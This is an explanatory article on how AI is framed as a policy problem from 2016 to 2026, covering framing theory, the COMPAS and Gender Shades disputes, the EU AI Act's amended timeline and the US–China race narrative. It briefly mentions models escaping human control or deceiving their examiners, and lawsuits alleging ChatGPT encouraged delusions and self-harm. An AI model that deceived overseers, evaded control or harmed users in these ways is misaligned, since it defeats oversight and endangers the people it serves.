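# Ethics issue, innovation race or existential threat: how AI is framed as a policy problem, 2016–2026

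## What is a frame, and how can one technology be several different problems?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do work that otherwise takes human intelligence, from recognising faces to writing software. AI policy is what governments and international bodies do about these systems, such as passing laws, funding research, banning exports and negotiating agreements with one another. Governments published the first AI policy documents in 2016, and by early 2020 at least 50 countries had a national AI strategy or were writing one, according to an OECD count that Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues (2022) cite in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. These documents differed on what counts as AI, and governments, companies, researchers and campaigners have never agreed on what kind of problem it is.

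Four frames recur. The ethics-and-rights frame presents AI as a source of present harm: discrimination, surveillance, loss of privacy and decisions nobody has to answer for. The race frame presents it as an economic or military contest, usually between the United States and China, that a country must win or lose. The catastrophic-risk frame presents it as a possible cause of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. The development-and-equity frame, common among governments of the Global South (the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific), presents it as a resource that only a few countries have.

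### What a frame does

The word "frame" has a fairly exact meaning in communication research. Entman's *Framing* (1993) says that to frame an issue is to pick out some parts of reality and make them salient, meaning easier for an audience to notice, understand and remember. A complete frame defines a problem, names a cause, passes a moral judgement and recommends a remedy. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American news. Reporters who used it picked out certain foreign events, such as civil wars, as problems, blamed communist rebels, judged the rebels to be atheistic aggressors, and presented American support for the other side as the remedy. Many texts include only some of these four parts. A minister who mentions "the AI race" in passing, for example, names a problem but leaves the audience to work out the remedy.

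Selecting which facts to mention can be enough to change what people choose. Entman retells an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain; another offered a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those who read this version, 72 percent chose the certain option. Other participants read about the same two programmes in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die for certain; under the second, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of this group chose the certain option, although both descriptions were accurate.

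What a frame leaves out matters as much as what it includes. Entman observes that in the American debate before the 1991 Gulf War, the news offered only two remedies, war now or sanctions now with war probably later. It left out negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Journalists did not think negotiation newsworthy, so few people heard the case for it, and politicians therefore felt no pressure to consider it.

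Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced readers, because salience depends on what they already believe. For example, a committed civil libertarian may reject compulsory HIV testing even when a pollster asks about it purely as a public health matter. This caution applies to most research on AI framing.

### One training run, four problems

Suppose an American company announces that it will train a model with ten times the computing power of its last one. Everyone in this invented example agrees on the facts. The training text comes from the open web and includes personal data and the prejudices of its writers. Employers and welfare offices are waiting to buy the model. A Chinese developer is some months behind. The company's own researchers are not sure what the model will be able to do, or whether it will reliably follow instructions. The chips will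 all be in one American state, and most countries own few or none like them.

| | Ethics-and-rights | Race | Catastrophic-risk | Development-and-equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Problem** | Job applicants and benefit claimants will face biased decisions that they cannot contest | The country could lose its lead, and with it economic and military strength | The model could slip out of human control, or help someone kill on a mass scale | Most of the world will have no say over the model and little share in its benefits |
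| **Cause** | The company trains on prejudiced and personal data and sells to institutions that answer to nobody for the results | The rival is investing heavily while permits and rules slow the builders at home | Developers add capabilities faster than anyone learns to control them | Chips, capital and skilled staff sit in a few rich countries |
| **Moral judgement** | It is wrong to profit from harm to people who have the least power to object | A government that lets an authoritarian rival set the terms fails its citizens | No company has the right to gamble with everybody's life | It is unjust that people everywhere supply the data while a few countries keep the gains |
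| **Remedy** | Bias audits before sale, a right of appeal, bans on some uses | Faster permits, public money, export controls (legal limits on selling advanced chips abroad) | Safety tests during training, a power to halt the run, international limits | Shared computing power, open models, seats for Global South governments where others now write the rules |

The training run's place changes from column to column. The security official sees it as part of the remedy, while the researcher worried about catastrophe sees it as the problem. The rights campaigner cares less about the run than about the sale that follows, and a minister in a country without chips may object mainly to where it takes place. Many of the remedies are compatible. For example, a government could both audit the model for bias and restrict chip exports. The frames conflict most over whether the run should go ahead at all.

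### Why the facts do not settle it

The planning theorist Donald Schön and the social policy scholar Martin Rein spent years on disputes that more information does not shrink. In *Frame-reflective policy discourse*, Rein and Schön (1991) describe "stubborn" controversies, such as those over nuclear arms and welfare, which elections or bargaining may quieten for a time but evidence seldom ends. They object to the usual advice to separate questions of fact from questions of value and settle the facts first, because the parties build the problem out of facts, values, theories and interests all at once, and so disagree even about what they disagree about. Braun, in *Between representation and narration*, adds that in Rein and Schön's account the frame determines what each party counts as a fact and even what it takes its own interests to be. The same building works can be "urban renewal" to one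 resident and "gentrification" to another, and each label implies different culprits and different next steps.

If everyone in the example of the invented company learned that the Chinese developer was two months behind rather than six, the security official would think the case for speed much stronger. The rights campaigner would wonder what this had to do with welfare claimants. The safety researcher might accept the number but draw the opposite conclusion from the official, that the two countries urgently need an agreement.

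Frames can still be criticized, and some are better than others. A frame selects which claims get attention, but those claims are true or false, and people can test many of them. An auditor can send the model matched job applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Evaluators can run the American and the Chinese model on the same tasks. Anyone with good enough records can count chips by country. The chance that a future system escapes control is much harder to establish beforehand. Researchers can, however, test some claims it partly rests on, such as whether present models deceive the people who examine them. But no test can determine which of the true claims a government should act on first.

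A failed claim ought to weaken a frame that relies on it, but often does so slowly. Schön called the step from data to recommendations the "normative leap". Laetus in Praesens' *Normative leap* reports Schön's view that a sufficiently attached believer can fit any evidence into a frame. Ulnicane and colleagues argue that hopes and fears about AI shape policy agendas and budgets whether or not they turn out to be right.

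Frames change, usually because somebody works to change them. A framing contest is a struggle between actors over whose definition of a problem is accepted, and Braun describes a long one at the United Nations. At the 1974 population conference in Bucharest, the governments of rich countries controlled the agenda, and they treated population growth in poor countries as a source of instability and so a threat to American security. Twenty years later, after sustained work by women's organisations, the Cairo conference adopted a programme that gave a central place to women's reproductive rights. It is disputed whether the organisations had won, since radical feminists thought that population planners had adopted feminist language but kept their own goals. Braun has a similar worry about Schön and Rein's hope that opponents could reach a settlement by reflecting on their frames, because a settlement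 can leave an unequal arrangement in place.

### What a remedy assumes

Frames are easiest to spot in speeches and harder to see in a budget line or a technical standard, whose writers may never mention a problem. The political scientist Carol Bacchi suggests starting from the remedy and working backwards. In *Introducing the 'What's the Problem Represented to be?' approach*, Bacchi (2012) argues that what someone proposes to do reveals what that person thinks needs to change. If a government offers women training courses to improve their chances of promotion, it implies that women's lack of training is what holds them back, and it draws attention away from the employers who decide whom to promote.

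Bacchi follows this opening question with five more, about the assumptions behind the problem, how people came to see it that way, what goes unquestioned, what effects follow, and how the account spread and might be challenged. Applying them to the table reveals assumptions that its columns do not state. A bias audit assumes that the welfare office should automate its decisions and only needs a fairer tool. Export controls treat the danger as a matter of who owns the chips, while a power to halt the run treats it as a matter of one company's conduct at one moment. A training course for officials in a country without chips would make their lack of skill the problem and leave ownership of the chips unquestioned. According to Braun, the political theorist Mary Hawkesworth criticizes development policy in general on similar grounds, arguing that when experts attribute poverty to conditions inside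 poor countries, rich countries have nothing to change.

Bacchi differs from Entman in looking for assumptions that policymakers may never have noticed, rather than for spin. This matters for fairness to the people who use these frames, because someone who speaks of an AI race may be promoting something or may simply have picked up the idea without examining it. Bacchi also asks analysts to put the same six questions to their own proposals. Bacchi denies that the method makes any one truth as good as another, since the way a policy defines a problem has real effects on the people who live under it.

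### When the claim is about survival

Frames matter between states as well as within them if constructivism is right. Constructivists in international relations hold that states' interests depend on shared ideas and identities as well as on material power. *The Thrust of Wendtian Constructivism*, published by E-International Relations, quotes the core claims of Alexander Wendt, the best-known constructivist: states are the main actors, the most important structures among them consist of shared understandings, and those structures partly create states' identities and interests. Rival schools derive interests from human nature or domestic politics instead. Constructivists still think material things count, but that their meaning varies with the relationship between states. Britain has more nuclear warheads than North Korea, but American planners worry about North Korea's. Similarly, a warehouse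 of advanced chips outside Shanghai means something different to American officials than an identical one outside London.

Securitisation is a narrower theory about one especially powerful way of framing an issue, which is to present it as a threat to survival so that exceptional measures become acceptable. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School of security studies, set it out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. They treat the word "security" as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as a promise or a bet does. *Securitisation Theory* and a companion essay, both from E-International Relations, describe roughly the following sequence.

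1. A speaker, usually someone with authority, says that a danger threatens the existence of something people value. The theory's name for the valued thing is the "referent object". It may be a state, a people or the human species.
2. So far this is only an attempt, a "securitising move". The speaker has claimed a right to act outside the normal rules and does not yet have it.
3. An audience accepts the claim or turns it down. Depending on the case, that could be a legislature, the voters or allied governments.
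4. If the audience accepts, the issue rises above ordinary politics, and leaders can break procedures that would otherwise bind them.

In the case of the invented company, a president might declare that losing the AI race would end the nation's independence, and use that to justify waiving environmental review for the data centre. A group of scientists might declare that the model could end humanity, and ask the state to seize the chips. The two arguments have the same form but differ in what is to be saved. The responses in the rights and development columns are mostly ordinary politics: statutes, courts, budgets and negotiations.

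Calling a move securitising describes what the claim of a threat accomplishes, whether or not the threat is real. A government may need emergency powers against a real emergency. But *Key Concept* (Critical Legal Thinking, 2025) explains that members of the Copenhagen School worried about the consequences, because security talk can set off escalating responses outside legal and political limits. The classic case is the security dilemma, in which one state arms for defence, others cannot be sure of its motives and arm too, and all end up less safe. Stritzel (2007) finds internal tensions in the theory and much that is vague. With AI, the vagueness is most troublesome at the third step, because it is often unclear whose acceptance counts or what would show that they had given it.

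### How many frames are there?

Researchers disagree on how many frames there are. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) find three outlooks: warnings of existential risk, a call to accelerate, and criticism of present harms. They group people by what they consider risky and use one manifesto-like text for each group. Because accelerationists see regulation as a threat to both innovation and geopolitical advantage, concerns about business and national rivalry fall in the same group.

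Ulnicane and colleagues, who studied government strategies and similar papers, also find three frames, but different ones: AI as a revolution, AI as a field of global competition and collaboration, and AI as something whose benefits, risks and responsibilities policymakers must balance. In *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues draw on the same larger study of 49 documents from 2016 to 2018 but divide the material differently. They separate an ethics frame, in which the remedy is voluntary principles, from a governance frame, in which the dominance of a few large companies is to blame and the state and the public have a larger role.

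Part of the trouble is that "frame analysis" covers several activities. Dodge and Metze (2024), in *Approaches to policy framing*, reviewed 68 articles from four policy journals and distinguished five approaches. Some scholars treat frames as stable objects and measure how often they occur, while others study how people make sense of an issue as they talk. Counting requires fixed categories, which Braun criticizes by asking bluntly why an analyst who already knows the frames would need to look for them.

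Economic innovation is the hardest case to place in the four-frame division. Some studies that count frames in news coverage or in the US Congress separate it from geopolitical competition, and they have good reason to, because a founder who wants lighter rules may have no foreign rival in mind, and a general worried about Chinese drones may care little about growth. The four-frame division keeps economic and military contests together because in both, falling behind is seen as the failure and much of the proposed remedy is to build faster. An argument for growth that mentions no competitor fits the race frame only loosely.

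None of these schemes treats development and equity as a separate frame, probably in large part because of the texts chosen. The 49 documents came from the European Union, the United States and international bodies based there, and when Ulnicane and colleagues surveyed national strategies, they found very little activity in Africa and Latin America. Counting strategies leaves out governments that haven't published one, even if their diplomats speak about AI at the United Nations.

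## What does it mean to treat AI as a matter of ethics and rights?

Treating AI as a matter of ethics and rights means claiming that AI systems already harm identifiable people and that some person or institution is answerable for the harm. Neither claim depends on how capable AI becomes. For example, even a simple risk score can help keep someone in jail, and whoever sold, bought or relied on it could have checked it first.

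The strongest version of the argument is about power as well as error. Defendants, job applicants and benefit claimants seldom choose the software that sorts them, usually cannot see how it works, and often lack the money to challenge it. A flawed product can repeat the same mistake in every office that buys it, and so harm more people than one prejudiced official could. Officials can also blame the computer, and may stop feeling responsible for decisions that are still legally theirs. Supporters add that governments have long experience with discrimination, privacy and unsafe products, and many supporters say that talk of human extinction distracts from these harms.

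### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is software from the American company Northpointe that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Courts use such scores in decisions about bail and sometimes sentencing. In 2016 *Machine Bias*, an article by the investigative newsroom ProPublica, made COMPAS famous with the story of two people arrested for petty theft in Florida. The software rated Borden, a black teenager, as high risk and Prater, a white man with earlier convictions for armed robbery, as low risk. When the article appeared, Borden had no new charges and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

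Two cases prove little, so the reporters checked a whole county. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they used a public records request to get the scores of people assessed in Broward County in 2013 and 2014, then matched the scores with later criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, leaving out traffic tickets and some other minor matters, and treated any score of 5 or more as "higher risk". The results below are for black and white defendants, who made up most of the 7,214 people in this part of the analysis.

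| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those not rearrested, share rated higher risk | 45% (805 of 1,795) | 23% (349 of 1,488) |
| Of those rearrested, share rated low risk | 28% (532 of 1,901) | 48% (461 of 966) |
| Of those rated higher risk, share rearrested | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |

ProPublica and Northpointe both had their arithmetic right but disagreed about whether the COMPAS risk score was fair. ProPublica concluded that it was biased against black defendants because its errors were uneven across races. Northpointe replied that a score is fair if it means the same thing for everybody, and that a higher-risk rating was about equally reliable for black and white defendants.

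ProPublica's data did contain a mistake, but it does not strengthen either side's case. Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that the reporters had dropped people whom they could not follow for two full years, but only if those people had not reoffended. This left 998 too many reoffenders in the data and raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. Correcting the mistake barely changes the error rates. The false positive rate, which is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool wrongly flags, does not change at all because it is calculated only from people who did not reoffend.

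### Why the two measures conflict

It would be natural to ask Northpointe to satisfy both standards. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that this is impossible when one group is rearrested more often than the other, unless the tool makes no mistakes. In the Broward data, 51 percent of black and 39 percent of white defendants were rearrested. The proof follows from one equation:

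false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FNR (false negative rate) is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ.

In a hypothetical county, the tool scores 1,000 black and 1,000 white defendants, and 500 of the black defendants and 400 of the white defendants reoffend. The tool correctly flags 60 percent of the reoffenders in each group, or 300 black and 240 white defendants. Northpointe's standard requires a flag to be equally reliable for both groups. If 60 percent of flags are correct in each group, the tool must flag 500 black and 400 white defendants in total, including 200 black and 160 white defendants who do not reoffend. Since 500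 black and 600 white defendants do not reoffend, the false positive rate is 40 percent for black defendants and about 27 percent for white defendants, even though nobody programmed the tool to treat the groups differently.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions: a score of, say, 30 percent means a 30 percent chance of reoffending in each group; people who reoffend get the same average score in each group; and so do people who do not reoffend. A method can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at equal rates, and it can come close only if one of those cases nearly holds. The theorem also covers human decision-makers, so returning to unaided judges would not avoid the conflict.

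These proofs weaken the charge that uneven errors show a defective or malicious design, but they do not show that COMPAS was fair. Chouldechova points out that fairness is a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one, and that the harm depends on what a court does with the score. Where a high score brings a stricter penalty, false positives deprive people of liberty, and a group with more false positives suffers more harm. Where it brings extra support, a high score may be a benefit. Both sides also used arrests to measure p. If police arrest black residents more readily for the same conduct, a score can be equally reliable for both groups as a predictor of arrest but a poor guide to who commits crimes. Somebody has to choose which kind of error to equalise, and the frame's second claim, that someone is answerable, applies to that choice at least as much as to the software.

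### Gender Shades

The other founding study did not raise this dilemma, because the companies could reduce errors for the group with the highest error rate without making the product worse for anyone else. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. Products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ classified between 87.9 and 93.7 percent of faces correctly overall. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time.

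About 80 percent of the people in one existing test set and 86 percent in another had lighter skin, so these sets could not show which groups the errors affected most. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for the high share of women in parliament and the range of skin colour. A dermatologist assigned the final skin-type labels using a six-point medical scale. The three products were wrong 20.8, 34.5 and 34.7 percent of the time for darker-skinned women, while none was wrong more than 0.8 percent of the time for lighter-skinned men.

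To check whether better European photographs explained the gap, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where image quality was consistent and members of parliament had a wide range of skin colours. The gap remained, with error rates of 23.8 to 36.0 percent for darker-skinned women. As a possible cause, they suggested that skin colour may go together with face shapes or styles of presenting gender that were rare in the training photographs. The study tested how accurately software classified people by sex, which is a different task from matching a suspect to a police photograph, so its relevance to wrongful arrest is an inference, though a reasonable one.

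*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) reports that all three companies released new versions within seven months, and that their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, still had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 percent for the same group. This comparison suggests that public embarrassment prompted the improvements, although the companies were not a random sample and some might have improved anyway.

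Rights campaigners do not necessarily want face recognition to improve, because a protester may have more to fear from the software when it identifies people accurately. As with the bias audit in the welfare office, an accuracy test does not settle whether the police should have the software at all.

### Principles for developers, claims for everyone else

The ethics-and-rights frame contains two strands that people often conflate. The ethics strand concerns how a responsible developer or organisation ought to behave, and it typically produces principles, codes, training and review boards. The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka, whom Ulnicane and colleagues quote, define ethical governance as processes, procedures, cultures and values that secure the highest standards of behaviour. The rights strand concerns the claims that people affected by AI have against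 others, and which court or regulator will uphold those claims.

When a hiring program rejects an applicant, a company that follows ethical principles may test the program for bias, explain the decision and apologise for a mistake, but the principles give the applicant no way to make it do so. A legal right lets the applicant compel the company to act, but only if the applicant finds out that a program was involved, can get evidence and can wait for a ruling. Principles, however, can cover conduct that no legislature has thought of yet, which was an advantage when the technology was changing faster than statutes.

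The ethics strand came first. Governments, companies and international bodies issued many sets of principles, and *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) compared 84 of them. It found that the documents converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy, but differed on what these words meant and how to put them into practice. In the COMPAS dispute, for example, Northpointe and ProPublica could both have signed a commitment to fairness while meaning different things by it. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles, and in 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics. Neither is legally binding.

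### Ethics washing

Critics soon called this activity "ethics washing", by analogy with greenwashing. They charged that companies and governments adopt principles to look responsible, and so avoid or delay binding rules. Ulnicane and colleagues note this suspicion among scholars of AI ethics, along with the complaint that principles are vague and hard to apply. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, adds a structural reason for doubt. Medical ethics works partly because doctors owe duties to their patients and can lose their licences, whereas AI developers are unlicensed and have no comparable duty to the people their systems affect.

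A well-known accusation came from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group that wrote AI ethics guidelines for the European Commission, the EU's executive. Metzinger had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. In *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), he complained that the final guidelines had softened them into "critical concerns", and blamed the large number of industry representatives in the group.

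Defenders of soft principles reply that these prepared the ground for hard law, and the European record gives them a fair amount of support. The preamble to the EU's AI Act of 2024 refers to the expert group's guidelines, and the Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's. The Act also bans social scoring, one of Metzinger's red lines, but it doesn't address autonomous weapons because it exempts military systems. Nearly six years passed between the guidelines and the first bans taking effect, and it is impossible to know what would have happened if Europe had gone straight to legislation. Both accounts can be true, since a company may endorse a principle to gain time while an official uses the same text to draft a statute.

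### What the EU law requires now

The AI Act sorts systems by how they might hurt people. It bans some practices, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, requires disclosure for others, and has separate rules for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. Although its aims include protecting fundamental rights, it works largely like product-safety law. Companies owe duties to regulators, and individuals get comparatively few legal claims.

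In July 2026 the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) amended the Act to postpone a large part of it, before most of the high-risk duties had begun to apply. The main dates are now as follows.

| Applies from | Obligation |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2026 | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system; machine-readable marking of AI-generated content from new systems; enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models |
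| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material; marking of content from generative systems already on sale before August |
| 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) | Duties for high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement |
| 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) | Duties for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already covers |

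The obligations already in force carry serious penalties. Since August, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company that breaks the new ban on "nudifier" apps can be fined €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The Commission had not proposed that ban. The European Parliament added it during the negotiations, according to the law firm summary *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (Lewis Silkin, 2026).

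The delay affects the provisions closest to the frame's original concerns. The duties for a hiring program or a European equivalent of COMPAS would probably now start in December 2027. Even then, they will not apply to a system already on the market unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A company could therefore keep selling an unchanged hiring program for years without meeting the requirements.

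The lawmakers say they postponed the rules because technical standards were late, many countries had not set up their supervisory authorities, and keeping the old date would have raised costs unjustifiably. They maintain that the level of protection stays the same. The rules on paper do offer the same protection, but someone whom a biased system turns down in 2027 will have less protection than under the old date. The amendment does help auditors by allowing developers and users of any AI system, where strictly necessary, to process sensitive personal data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, which is the kind of data needed to produce the COMPAS table.

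### A treaty with few ratifications

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU and with more members, has written the rights-based approach to AI into a treaty. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires governments to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and includes provisions on legal remedies and risk management. Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI* lists the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU among those that signed the treaty on the day it opened for signature in September 2024.

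Countries must ratify the convention, not just sign it, to be bound by it. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), and the Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including three from Council of Europe members (encyclopedia entry, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards the three. In June 2026 the Dutch government's Treaty Database still listed Canada, Iceland, Israel and Japan as having signed but not ratified (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The convention also lets each government decide how to cover private companies, which build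 most of the AI systems.

### The frame in 2026

American state attorneys general have gone to court without waiting for a treaty or a statute like the EU's. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in June 2026, and eight attorneys general followed on 14 October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, although it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to what it calls industry-leading protections for young users and says it wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

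These suits have both elements of the frame, injured people and a defendant, but the injury is of a different kind. COMPAS affected people through officials' decisions about them, while the states' case concerns a product's responses to its own users, often in private and over many conversations. Statistics like ProPublica's will be less useful here, because a court may have to decide whether a particular conversation contributed to a particular death. The allegations remain unproven.

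Pope Leo XIV took up the ethics of AI in *Magnifica Humanitas*, published in May 2026. Newsweek (2026), in *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching*, notes that his first encyclical, a formal letter of Catholic teaching, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. In October he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility, and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight. Catholic World News (2026), in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, also reports him saying that many of the principles are already known and that institutions, above all international ones, are now needed to put them into practice, a point critics of ethics washing could endorse.

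## What does it mean to treat AI as a race?

Treating AI as a race means judging a policy by whether it puts the country ahead of or behind a rival. Someone who thinks this way may worry less about the applicants a biased hiring program rejects in 2027 than about how far European developers will have fallen behind by then.

1. AI will largely decide which countries are rich and which can win wars.
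2. Leads compound, so a country that falls behind finds it harder and harder to catch up.
3. The rival will keep building whatever anyone else does.
4. A world in which the rival leads would be dangerous.
5. So the main risk is delay at home, and the government should remove whatever causes it.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If leads did not compound, a country could let others make the mistakes and then copy what worked. If the rival were willing to stop, an agreement might be cheaper and safer than a contest. If the rival's lead were harmless, there would be little reason to hurry.

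"Leads compound" can mean that the leader's advantage grows in capability or that it grows in time. Suppose two countries both improve their AI by 50 percent a year, and the leader starts at 100 on some scale and the rival at 80. Five years later they stand at about 759 and 608. The gap has grown from 20 points to about 150, but the rival still needs six or seven months to reach the leader's present level. For the rival to fall further behind in time, being ahead must also make the leader improve faster. If being ahead let the leader improve by 60 percent a year while the rival stayed at 50, the rival would be about 16 months behind after five years.

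Such an effect is plausible because good AI can help build better AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) oppose racing but think the early stages of this process may already be visible, given how much AI engineering now depends on AI coding agents.

### The fear of an authoritarian lead

The fourth premise gives the frame its moral force. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, led the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to advise on AI and defence. Their *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair* describes the contest as one of values and calls China's domestic use of AI for surveillance and repression a chilling precedent. The Chinese government's 2017 AI plan gives this view some support. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017),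 officials expect AI to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and to play an irreplaceable role in keeping society stable.

More capable AI would raise the stakes. Dictators have always needed many people to inform, arrest and shoot for them, and some regimes have fallen when those people refused. A government whose AI read every message and steered every drone would need far fewer people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, worries about this in his essay *Situational Awareness*. According to the *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he fears that if China reached superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) first, the result could be a stable totalitarian regime over the whole world.

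This argument can persuade people who don't think the United States is virtuous, as long as they think that voters, courts and newspapers restrain an American president better than anything restrains the Chinese Communist Party. On this view, if only Americans held back, the technology would still arrive, and they would have less say over it. At its best, the frame also includes a safety argument for hurrying now, which is that a comfortable lead makes it possible to slow down later. Aschenbrenner argues that a country two years ahead can spend six months testing a dangerous system and still be first, while a country two weeks ahead cannot.

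### Three ways to win

People who speak of an AI race may have quite different contests in mind.

| | Economic innovation | Military advantage | First to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Winning means** | The world buys your AI and builds to your standards | Your forces can deter or defeat the rival's | You build AI far more capable than humans before anyone else does |
| **Losing means** | Lost income and dependence on foreign suppliers | Coercion or defeat | Living on the winner's terms, perhaps for good |
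| **Finishing line** | None | None, since the balance can shift again | The moment one side gets there |
| **Typical remedy** | Lighter rules, research money, exports | Faster adoption by the armed forces, limits on the rival's chips | A crash programme with strict secrecy |

The premises are not equally strong in each. Economic competition can have several winners, and a country can benefit from a rival's success. For example, if a Chinese company made the best software for finding tumours, American patients would be better off using it, though American companies would lose sales.

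Military strength is relative, so one side's gain is much more clearly the other's loss, but the gain may not last. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, points out that private companies drive much of AI development, so military applications may spread quickly and leave innovators with little advantage. If military uses prove hard to derive from commercial products, however, the United States and China would keep more of an edge, and a country that failed to adapt would suffer more.

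"Arms race" is a poor name for the whole contest. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, found that scholars tend to reject the term because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. They do accept that there could be an arms race in military AI.

Of the three races, the race to superintelligence depends most on compounding. Aschenbrenner expects AI that matches human researchers to produce vastly superhuman AI within about a year. If he is right, a lead of a few months could be decisive. If progress is slower, or spies can steal the results, this race has no clear finish line and looks more like the other two. A speaker's evidence may therefore apply to only one of the races. Figures for market share or published papers, for example, are relevant to the economic contest but are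 little help in judging whether a nation's survival is at stake.

### From Beijing's plan to a "Manhattan Project"

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its AI plan in July 2017. The plan called AI "a new focus of international competition" and set out to build a "first-mover advantage". It set targets for the core AI industry to be worth over 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, and aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.

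American readers focused on the 2030 goal, but the officials who drafted the plan thought they were joining a race that others had started. In DigiChina's translation, they write that the major developed countries already treat AI as a strategy for competitiveness and security, and admit that China lags in basic theory, high-end chips and talent. Much of the plan concerns an ageing population, pollution and slowing growth. It also promises laws, ethical norms and ways to assess AI's safety. According to *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018), China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets.

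Six weeks later the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, told students that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". People have quoted the line ever since, usually without what he said next. According to the Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017), he also said a monopoly would be "strongly undesirable" and promised to share Russian know-how with other nations.

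John Allen, a retired American general who sat on the board of the AI company SparkCognition, and Amir Husain, the company's founder, quoted only the first part that autumn. Their essay, *The next space race is artificial intelligence*, which Gulf News carried, compares Putin with Lyndon Johnson, who had warned in the 1950s that whoever won the space race would control the Earth. They wanted more public research money, more green cards for experts, faster patents and tax breaks for AI start-ups. They also warned against export restrictions, arguing that American curbs on encryption, processors and drones had only created markets for foreign competitors. They dismissed Elon Musk as an alarmist for warning that AI could be dangerous.

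The military version was older. *US risks losing artificial intelligence arms race to China and Russia* (Cohen, 2017) traces the Pentagon's idea that AI would define the next generation of warfare to 2014. It also reports Work's warning of a new "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

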